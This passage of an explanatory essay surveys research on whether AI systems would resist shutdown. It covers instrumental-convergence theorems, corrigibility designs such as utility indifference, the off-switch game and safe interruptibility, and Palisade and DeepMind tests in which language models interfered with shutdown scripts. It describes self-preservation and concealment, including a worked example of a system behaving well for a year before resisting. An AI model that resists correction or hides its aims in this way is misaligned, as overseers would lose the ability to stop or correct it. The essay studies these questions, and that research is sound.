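Gallow then imagines a superintelligence whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. Given any two options, including staying on and being off, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. In more complicated decisions, it is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and choosing options that lead to further choices. None of these is a general bias towards survival. In one of Gallow's cases, the machine can take a safe option and end the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives,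 face the same choice again. If it settles on a whole plan at the start, it will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

These results are less reassuring about off-switches than they may sound. Gallow also proves that when such a machine faces *n* options in a single decision, it has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular option. If resisting shutdown is one of three options, the chance that it resists is at least 25%. Gallow concedes that a machine biased towards keeping its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change them. People who switch off a misbehaving system usually want to change it before turning it back on.

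*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it never has the goal and neglects the means to it at the same time. If this is right, a rational machine need not resist reprogramming, but it might still resist a shutdown that left its goal unchanged and unachieved.

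*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose survival, and will sometimes take a risk or give something up to survive. The reason is that survival gives the agent more power. In Tarsney's simplest sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about everything it could before and something else too. A surviving agent can do nothing, just like a destroyed one, if that serves its goals, but it also has other options.

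Tarsney and Gallow disagree mainly about whether being off is a different outcome from being on and idle. Tarsney treats them as the same, "with a modicum of idealization". Gallow allows the machine to prefer one to the other, and a machine with random desires is as likely to prefer being off as to dislike it. Tarsney's assumption suits the coffee robot, which has preferences about coffee but not about its own condition. Gallow's suits a machine whose developers have managed to give it a preference about shutdown itself. Neither Tarsney nor Gallow can tell which kind of machine developers will build.

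Tarsney also finds that power often predicts little about an agent's choices, because many options cannot be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 50% chance, with the other three sharing the remaining 50%. An agent that would be happy with three of the four outcomes prefers the first option, but an agent that wants only one prefers the second, so we can't predict the choice without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks power predicts choices better when a machine has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

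Thorstad accepts that power is useful but asks how far a machine would go to get it. Money is useful to him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he values other things. The argument for catastrophe works only if machines would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that they would.

Much of his paper deals with theorems by Turner and colleagues, which seem to show that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. In a simplified case, a machine can either enter an "off" state for good or enter a room where it can settle in one of two other states. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six different orders. In four of them, the highest reward is in the room, so the machine does better by staying on. If the room had 99 states instead of two, the machine would do better by staying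 on in 99% of the possible orders.

Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower people. He says a premise about shutdown belongs later in the argument, to answer the suggestion that people could easily switch off a system that was trying to take over. That suggestion is the "just unplug it" retort, so his objection does not weaken the reply that a machine would resist being switched off.

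Thorstad's other objections do affect the argument. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the machine can only do things like count sheep, and from which it can never return. Counting states now favours Dreamland over the room. Either machines would really go there, in which case the danger has an easy remedy, or they wouldn't, because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. Thorstad adds that a machine doesn't get its values at random. He wants to help an old lady across the road rather than rob her, and that isn't luck, however many crimes he could commit instead. Likewise, if training reliably steers a machine away from arrangements of rewards that favour resistance, it matters little that most arrangements would favour it.

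In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin challenges the second step. The claim that staying on "promotes" a goal requires an account of what promoting a goal is, and Sharadin argues that neither of the main accounts supports the dangerous conclusion. In the coffee example, "promotes" can mean raising the chance of a delivery from 0.9 to 1, so any difficulty must come from extending the claim to arbitrary goals.

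Critics have weakened the claim that almost any advanced machine would resist shutdown whatever its goals. They have done much less to weaken the conditional claim that a machine will resist if being off would frustrate its objective and it can resist without giving up much. This weaker claim is enough to show that people who say "just unplug it" can't assume the machine will cooperate, though not that the machine would win.

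### AlphaGo and the switch

Russell's second reply is that switching off a superintelligence won't work because it "will already have thought of that possibility and taken steps to prevent it". He compares saying people can "just switch it off" to saying they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by just putting stones on the right squares.

This is a fair criticism of the word "just". Knowing how to place a stone on a Go board doesn't help anyone beat AlphaGo. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly observe that a person who cannot predict a stronger chess program's moves can still predict who will win. So being unable to think of a way round the switch is no defence of "just unplug it".

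Players of Go start level, see the whole board and have the same kinds of move, but the builders of an AI system can set the conditions in their own favour. They decide what the system connects to, they can put the switch out of its reach, and they don't have to tell it where the switch is. Even a very strong Go player loses from a bad enough position. AlphaGo could not have stopped an opponent from turning off its computer, because its skill covered only Go.

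Russell's sentence conflates foreseeing a shutdown with preventing it. The foresight is easy to accept, since people have written about turning off machines since Turing, and a system that learns from large amounts of text will have encountered the idea. But preventing a shutdown also requires the means to do so. In the 2019 debate, LeCun said that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, whose size and needs leave it open to physical attack. He added that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. In fiction, HAL foresaw its shutdown but failed to prevent it. It learned of the crew's plan and killed most of them, but an astronaut got back in through an emergency airlock that HAL could not control and shut it down.

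LeCun went too far when he said that a second machine, built only to neutralise the first, "will win every time" if it has similar computing power. It can win only if someone sends it against the right target in time. Bengio thought Russell was worried that such defenders would be armed and could have badly chosen objectives.

The AlphaGo comparison therefore holds in contests where the machine has useful moves. Whether it has them depends partly on its makers, who have a commercial reason to provide them, because an agent with network access and permission to run programs can do more work than one without.

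### Too strong for any design, or too weak to need one

One view is that research on making machines accept shutdown is pointless, because no clever design will help against a machine capable enough to defeat every precaution, and an ordinary switch will stop any other machine.

Zador raised a similar dilemma in the debate, but against the claim that a coffee robot would kill people. He said that a robot that is not omnipotent would run a great risk by attacking humans, because they would retaliate, while an omnipotent one would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also something "we are trying to avoid".

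The first half of the dilemma treats every design as a barrier. A sufficiently capable machine might get through any barrier, but only if it has a reason to try. Motivation selection aims to remove that reason, and if it succeeds, the machine's ability to defeat the switch does no harm. Greater capability makes a mistake in the machine's objective more serious but doesn't by itself cause one.

Answering the second half requires further assumptions, starting with a middle range of capability in which a system can interfere with some precautions but not all of them. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that such a range exists, since OpenAI's agents got past some precautions but people could apparently still stop them. The answer also assumes that a system would hide its aims. A machine that would lose a struggle today may do better by behaving well until it can win one, and as Thorstad observes,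 a system that wished to disempower people "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans".

Suppose a system can achieve its objective only if it is still running in two years. If it never resists being switched off, it has a 40% chance of lasting that long, because its owners will probably replace it. If it resists now, it has a 10% chance. It can also behave well for a year and then resist. There is a 10% risk that someone switches it off during that year, but if it is still running at the end, its resistance has an 80% chance of success. That plan gives it a 72% chance overall (0.9 × 0.8), so it waits. The switch would work throughout that year, but the system's behavior gives nobody a reason to use it.

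Now suppose that engineers spend the year improving the switch, so that later resistance would succeed only 30% of the time. The system's overall chance of success if it waits and then resists falls to 27%, and it does best by never resisting. The dilemma omits this case, in which the machine is neither unstoppable nor harmless and its behavior depends on the design. But the engineers must finish within the year, while the old switch still gives them control.

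All this assumes a system that plans over years and hides what it is doing. Researchers who want goals to be conditional and short-term would say that nobody should build one. It also assumes that the middle range lasts long enough for people to use it. In 2019, Bengio worried that it might not. He wrote that as agents become more powerful, they find it easier to exploit flaws in their objectives and the flaws do more damage, which "does not leave much time and warning" to react.

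## Can a machine be built to accept being switched off?

If a machine resists shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from achieving its objective, its makers could look for an objective that doesn't give it this reason to resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned this into a technical problem. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people.

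Soares and colleagues agreed with the "just unplug it" reply for the AI systems of 2015, because anyone who found a bug in one could stop it and change it at will. They expected trouble from a system capable enough to consider ways of avoiding shutdown, such as disabling the shutdown code, persuading the programmers not to press the button, or building a second system without a button.

They asked for more than a machine that stops on command. A corrigible system should also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell someone about it. For the button itself they set five conditions:

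1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any other systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Apart from that, it does its job as well as it can.

A brick meets the first four. The difficulty is to meet them with a machine that is also good at something.

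They thought penalties for resistance were unpromising. If a system would gain by deceiving its programmers but loses points for deception, it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted a machine that never has an incentive to deceive its programmers.

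### Paying a machine to stop

An obvious approach is to reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this reward can cause problems by being either too large or too small.

Suppose a machine's job is worth 10 points if nobody presses its shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. If somebody does, the machine shuts down and receives a fixed reward instead. The machine can leave the button alone, or it can change the chance of a press to either 10% or 90%. The effort of changing it lowers the job's value to 9 points.

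| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | **15** | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The bold figures are the machine's expected reward if it behaves as its makers hope. The machine does better by obstructing the button if shutdown earns no reward, and by getting someone to press it if the reward is 20. If it can't reach the button, the safety device might cause harm, because the machine could deliberately do something harmful so that people will switch it off.

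In this example, the machine leaves the button alone if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If the machine loses only 0.1 points by interfering, the range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. The fewer points it loses by interfering, the more closely the designers have to match the reward to the value of the job.

### Indifference and its gaps

The reward needed to make a machine accept being switched off can change within a day. If the machine wins a lottery and its job becomes worth much more, the old reward is too small, and the machine again has an incentive to block the off button.

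The usual remedy is a reward that adjusts itself. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. To prevent this, a very intelligent AI would only have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to being destroyed.

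In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the machine receives a correction whenever someone presses the button. For each action *a* that it might take beforehand, the correction is

*f*(*a*) = E[job score | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown score | press, *a*],

where E stands for the expected value. The first term pays the machine for the work it will now miss. The second cancels whatever it expects to score for shutting down. It therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and it won't give up even a fraction of a point to change the odds.

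This machine does shut down on command, but it fails the fourth condition. If it were managing a construction project and writing software for the heavy machinery, making the cranes obey the shutdown button would take a little extra time. The machine wouldn't spend that time, however bad a runaway crane would be, because the correction makes up for any points it would lose in a shutdown. It likewise has no reason to maintain equipment that is useful only during a shutdown.

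Another gap is that the machine can raise its expected score by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The correction would also give the machine 10 when the button is pressed, so it builds the arm. On a larger scale, such a machine might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If it expected people to switch it off after something it counted as good news, it would have a reason to change their minds, or do something worse.

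Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating the expected score might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the cranes, because the method depends on compensating the machine for a shutdown. They also pointed out that "shut down" is hard to define for a machine that is halfway through constructing a building. It may endanger people nearby if it stops immediately, but if it first dismantles what it has built, part of it has to keep running for days.

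All these results concern an idealised machine that maximises an explicit formula. They show that some natural formulas fail. The paper leaves open whether a better one exists or whether researchers should give up on formulas of this kind.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) quotes Turing's remark about turning off the power. It models a robot that aims to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is, so the robot can treat a human's attempt to switch it off as information about what the human wants.

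The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human. *U* may be positive or negative. The human knows its value, but the robot has only a probability for each possibility. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

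A rational human lets the robot go ahead when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average value with every negative result replaced by zero. That can't be less than E[*U*], the value of acting, or 0, the value of switching itself off. So the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks *U* could be positive or negative.

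Suppose the robot believes that *U* is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The extra 3 points come from the 30% of cases in which the human stops the robot from doing 10 points of damage.

The robot gains from waiting only because the human's choice depends on *U*. If lightning switched the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of 4, or 2, and the robot would do better to act immediately.

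### When people make mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. Let *e* be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, whether that means stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Waiting is now worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 10 × *e* = 7 − 10*e*.

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below 0.3. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6 and the robot waits. If the human is wrong 40% of the time, waiting is worth 3 and the robot goes ahead without asking.

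The limit of 0.3 equals the probability that the action is bad because, when the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot waits only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure of being right waits only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. This is a problem for anyone who uses this design to defend the "just unplug it" reply, since a more capable machine will often be surer of itself and have more reason to doubt people's judgement.

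A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting. If it knows that *U* is +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), which is less than 10 unless the human never errs. If it knows that *U* is −10, it can switch itself off without consulting the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot is certain of what the human wants, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

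"The Off-Switch Game" doesn't treat every refusal to defer as a fault. It gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it's supposed to do and the toddler isn't able to correct it.

Their own model of error is gentler than a fixed *e*, because people in it make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

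Δ = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × P(*C*).

Here *r* measures how sharply the human's willingness to let the robot proceed rises with *U*, and P(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first part of the formula grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's choices track what is good. The second part is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed the assumptions about bell curves and types of error, and found that the robot's choice always depends on only five statistics.

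Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot with no idea what people want can't pick out an action worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted increased its incentive to defer to people but reduced the value of its work. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

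The human also has to know enough to judge the robot's actions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines what happens when the players don't see everything. Even a perfectly rational person who has only some of the facts will sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one, and those choices can look much like errors to a better-informed robot.

### A sign error

The argument for waiting also assumes that the robot is uncertain in the right way. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what would happen if the programmers had made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns what a person wants from what the person does.)

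In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus instead of a minus, so that the machine scores the disaster as +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because it scores that action above the safe one in either case. The disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5 points, which is more than the project can gain in all the other cases together.

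Letting the human issue a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty machine is still uncertain about the human's preferences and may learn from the command exactly what they are, but it then puts them into the wrong formula and keeps running.

Hard-coding the machine to stop on command, without weighing up whether to obey, does help. The human can then ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine does something else. This is worth 0.9 points on average, because it yields 1 point in the 90% of cases where the code is right and 0 where it is wrong. A hard-coded stop is roughly what people who say "just unplug it" have in mind, and in Carey's example it does better than the cleverer design.

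It stops working if the machine can reach its goal by a route where nobody can give the shutdown command. The faulty machine takes that route, with the same disastrous result. Carey then tried the remedies that Soares and colleagues had studied. A large reward for shutting down made even a correctly programmed machine shut down, so it did no useful work. A simple version of indifference worked if avoiding the button left the machine slightly worse off, but failed if avoiding it left the machine slightly better off, for example because it could use the button's parts for something else.

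Carey concluded that designers are unlikely to get an entire set of beliefs and values right, so they should look for systems that obey as long as one small, carefully checked module is correct. A shutdown button should still work when everything else has gone wrong, because that is when people need it most. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also found that deference is very sensitive to the assumptions, but its conclusion was somewhat more hopeful. A machine that is only nearly corrigible may still avoid the worst catastrophes, so corrigibility might be better treated as a matter of degree.

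### A machine that has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation of their game, which is that the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide.

The numbers above show why. With a human who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6. If the robot could block the switch and study people until it knew *U* for certain, it would get the full 7, minus whatever it lost through the delay and the blocking. This plan is better than waiting if that loss is less than 1.

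*Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. A machine that defers to people because they know something it doesn't has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can from them. If any doubt remains that no further evidence could settle, the machine acts on its average estimate. And if it can foresee reaching this point, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now so that it will still be running then.

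This wouldn't matter if the machine ended up with the right values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the bad case with an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It isn't sure of the colour, so its makers hope it will let them switch it off. Instead it asks them their favourite colour and goes ahead, because it was never uncertain about the flawed part of its goal, which was filling the universe with paperclips.

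The blog also published an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors. Russell said the paperclip AI is absolutely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out every goal except coloured paperclips from the start. A sensible design, he said, would begin with a very wide range of possible goals. If it still ended up 0.1% away from what people really want, people would probably do far better than they could by their own efforts. He added that a machine planning to "keep observing" should still let people stop it unless it is sure its observing does no harm.

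Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expected that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values. Nobody would need to switch off a machine with a perfect rule, but if one line were wrong, the machine would not let anyone correct it.

The disagreement is largely about how wrong the starting assumptions are likely to be. Yudkowsky's objection holds on the narrower question of the off switch, as the caveat from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggests.

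Language models also pose a practical difficulty. Developers make them by adjusting the weights until the output improves, and Astral Codex Ten observes that this process has no natural place to insert "be uncertain about what people want". Russell replied that future systems might combine such models with parts that people can program directly.

### Interrupting a machine while it learns

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied a different problem, which arises even if the machine has the right goal. They asked what a machine that learns by trial and error from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, would learn from repeated interruptions.

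In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A robot might learn in the same way to avoid the person who can switch it off.

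Orseau and Armstrong call a machine safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to behave as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Part of their solution is to have an interrupt button take over the machine's behaviour for a while, so that the machine doesn't treat the interruption as part of its environment, and the rest depends on how the machine learns.

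Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + *γ* × (value of the *best* next action)
- Sarsa: reward + *γ* × (value of the next action the robot *actually takes*)

Suppose the button forces the robot to stop on half of its trips. Ignoring the discount factor *γ*, which makes later rewards count for less, Q-learning still values going outside at 1, because the best action there is to carry a box. Sarsa averages in the forced stops and gets 0.5, less than the 0.6 for staying in. So Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Orseau and Armstrong made Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change. After an interruption, it updates its estimate using an action it would normally have chosen instead of the one the button imposed.

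They also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to behave well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It does show that resistance isn't inevitable, but nobody could build the agent, since it would need unlimited computing power.

These machines accept interruption because they learn as if it won't happen again. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) therefore classes this approach as "ignorance", alongside indifference and uncertainty. Ignorance is a less reassuring basis for safety if the machine can read about its own off switch. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether their result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the machine's behaviour directly. Developers now train language models with descendants of those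 methods, so the theorem about Q-learning doesn't cover these models.

It also doesn't carry over easily to several machines at once. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind, even though his brake works, so Bob's car learns to follow closely. El Mhamdi and colleagues found ways to prevent this, which in some cases require the machines to detect interruptions and not learn from them.

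### "Google's big red button"

Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and the paper made the news in June 2016. According to ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful*, the button was meant to stop any AI from becoming intelligent enough to rule the human race. TechRadar's *Don't panic* described a kill switch that would let operators turn off superintelligent systems "no matter how big their egos get". Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016) reported on a study meant to ensure that people could pull the plug on self-learning machines.

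The phrase "big red button" came from the paper's abstract, not from the journalists. But Orseau and Armstrong took the button for granted and asked how pressing it affects learning. Their proofs don't limit how intelligent a machine can become. El Mhamdi and colleagues called the press description misleading because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". They said the challenge is to train a machine that doesn't learn to avoid deactivation. Pickles, in the University of Oxford article *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, kept closer to the paper by saying that people could interrupt the machines "repeatedly". The warehouse robot, for example, goes back to work when the rain stops, whereas the term "kill switch" suggests one final press.

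The button in the proofs would also make a poor emergency stop. If it worked every time, the robot might never learn what would happen if it carried on, so the proofs require some presses to fail, though less often over time. On one of the schedules in the paper, about 7% of presses could still fail after a million steps. This is a worst-case condition for a theorem, and no one proposed using such a button in a real product.

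At least one reader, the blogger at Conscious Entities, connected the paper with the "just unplug it" reply. He recalled a colleague who used to say that computers would never be dangerous, because you could pull the plug out if they got cheeky. The blogger thought this was roughly right for old-fashioned software, given sensible backups, but less so for systems that learn. He wondered whether rewarding such systems for interruptions would make them lazy and encourage them to misbehave to get a rest, which is the same problem as the oversized shutdown reward.

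### No preference about how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley took up the problem that Soares and colleagues had left open and proved three theorems about it. They show that machines whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. The more a machine cares about distant results, the more it will give up now to control whether it is still running later.

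One of those conditions is that, for any two outcomes, the machine either prefers one or values both equally. Thornley proposes dropping this condition. The machine would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between a short run and a long one.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two holidays will choose whichever one includes a free lunch, but someone who can't decide between a holiday and a new bicycle may still be unable to decide when the holiday includes the lunch. Indifference failed in Carey's example because a tiny gain was enough to determine the choice. A machine that simply lacks a preference wouldn't be swayed so easily.

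To train such a machine, Thornley and colleagues put it through a series of short runs. They reward each run by how much the machine achieves out of what was possible in the time, and reduce the reward each time it repeats a run length it has already chosen in that series. The machine does best by working well at every length and choosing between lengths at random. They tested this on simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delayed the shutdown, and the agents learned to do both. The result is encouraging, but it can't show whether a more capable agent would keep the same preferences outside training.

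Other recent work keeps obedience and task performance in separate reward channels and ranks obedience first, so that no amount of task success can outweigh it. The proofs allow for some error in the machine's learning of each channel. They also show that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary machine will stay safe after someone has tampered with it, although auditors can check its behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

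### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving a machine the goal of being shut down. A machine that gained access to its own off button would press it. They compare this to a tripwire, because a machine that worked out how to escape human control would use that ability to switch itself off.

Soares and colleagues had already identified the main objection, that such a machine might threaten or harm people to make them press the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks.

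*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a machine whose first goal is to shut down and whose second, if it can't, is to be helpful. It runs in a deliberately weak sandbox inside another that is as strong as its makers can build. The inner sandbox is weak so that any ability that would worry the makers also lets the machine out, and a simple, reliable off button sits just outside it. For example, the makers could set up a public website and tell the machine that a single visit will shut it down. If it ever gains unrestricted access to the web, it can then shut itself down at once. To guard against manipulation, they could add puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier to solve than manipulating a real person.

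The details are hard to get right, because the makers don't want the machine to shut itself down by destroying the world, or to build other machines first to make sure it stays off. A language model may also have learned in training to finish every task, so it might delay the shutdown until it had completed its second goal.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that the design would keep people from ever creating a dangerous AI, but acknowledges that the proof assumes a lot. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is already enough to get out of the inner sandbox, and that people will test a machine between those levels before they try a stronger one. It also assumes that this machine will press the button immediately and that people will then stop building stronger machines.

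The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, for the same reason that Bostrom worried about impatient managers and tripwires. After each shutdown, a company could strengthen the inner sandbox and start again, until the machine was dangerous and still couldn't reach the button. Conitzer also considers an inner sandbox that holds for years. People could come to depend on the machine, perhaps for their survival, before it found a way out and switched itself off.

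## What have AI models done when told they would be shut down?

Most designs for AI systems that accept shutdown exist on paper or in small simulations, but companies already run language models as agents. Since 2025, several research groups have tested what these agents do when they learn that someone is about to stop them. The tests bear on the fourth assumption behind "just unplug it", that the machine does not prevent its own shutdown.

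Press reports often conflate three findings. A model may fail to stop because it is still working on its task, it may interfere with the shutdown in order to keep running, or it may interfere despite a clear order to allow the shutdown. The third undermines the "just unplug it" reply much more than the first, because an operator can tolerate a model that is slow to stop.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

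The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. In *Shutdown resistance in large language models*, posted in September 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of easy maths problems in an isolated computer environment. A model ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next use of the command would trigger a script that shut the machine down. A compliant model would run the command anyway and leave the task unfinished. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model interfered with the shutdown. It did about 1,000 runs for each condition.

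Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. He doesn't find this surprising, because Palisade had told the models to finish a task and nothing suggested that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

Resistance rates changed a great deal when Palisade told the models what to do about a shutdown. It first put the instruction in the user prompt, the message that sets the task. Asking the models to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade added that it should comply even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when Palisade wrote that this instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

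BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a write-up from a one-week project on an AI safety course, also notes that Palisade saw more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing text a developer supplies before the user's message. With the instruction there, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini still resisted in 23.4% of runs. This is awkward for developers, because the system prompt is the natural place for a rule that should hold whatever the user asks.

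Critics said that Palisade's instructions were ambiguous, and Palisade ran more tests in response. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording reduced resistance in most models but did not eliminate it, and that Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. The article doesn't say where in the prompt the stricter wording appeared, so these figures can't be compared with Grok 4's results for the user prompt.

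### An unfinished task or a wish to survive?

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind suggested instead that the models were trying to do what the user had asked and could not tell which of two conflicting instructions took priority. To test this, they built a similar environment, ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times per condition, and read the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

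Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. A run counted as compliant only if the model's first action after the notice was to fetch the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the notice appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over every other instruction, and this is how to comply | 100% |
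| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the notice arrives only after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but it did not always fight the shutdown in the other 93%. Often it tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which is a failure to stop but not an attempt to prevent the shutdown. In the next condition, it failed to comply in 16% of runs. In some of these it tried to interfere with the shutdown, while in others it only looked around the system. In all of them, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its progress.

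The last row is the most useful control. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after the final answer as before it, but Gemini never resisted afterward. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

A model with a perfect score may still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean record of that length is compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 0.3%. For 500 runs, the limit is about 0.6%. These limits apply only to the same prompt in the same environment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might return in a modified version, and they don't present their wording as a general solution.

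The new wording ranked the instructions, but it also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently taking that to be the way to accept a shutdown. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from each change.

The BlueDot project repeated both sides' experiments on a small scale, using Palisade's code and running o4-mini 100 times per condition. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs with Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, and in none with wording modelled on DeepMind's. The 15% is lower than Palisade's 23.4%, and the margins of error overlap only slightly, but both results were in the same direction as the originals.

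#### Where the two sides differ

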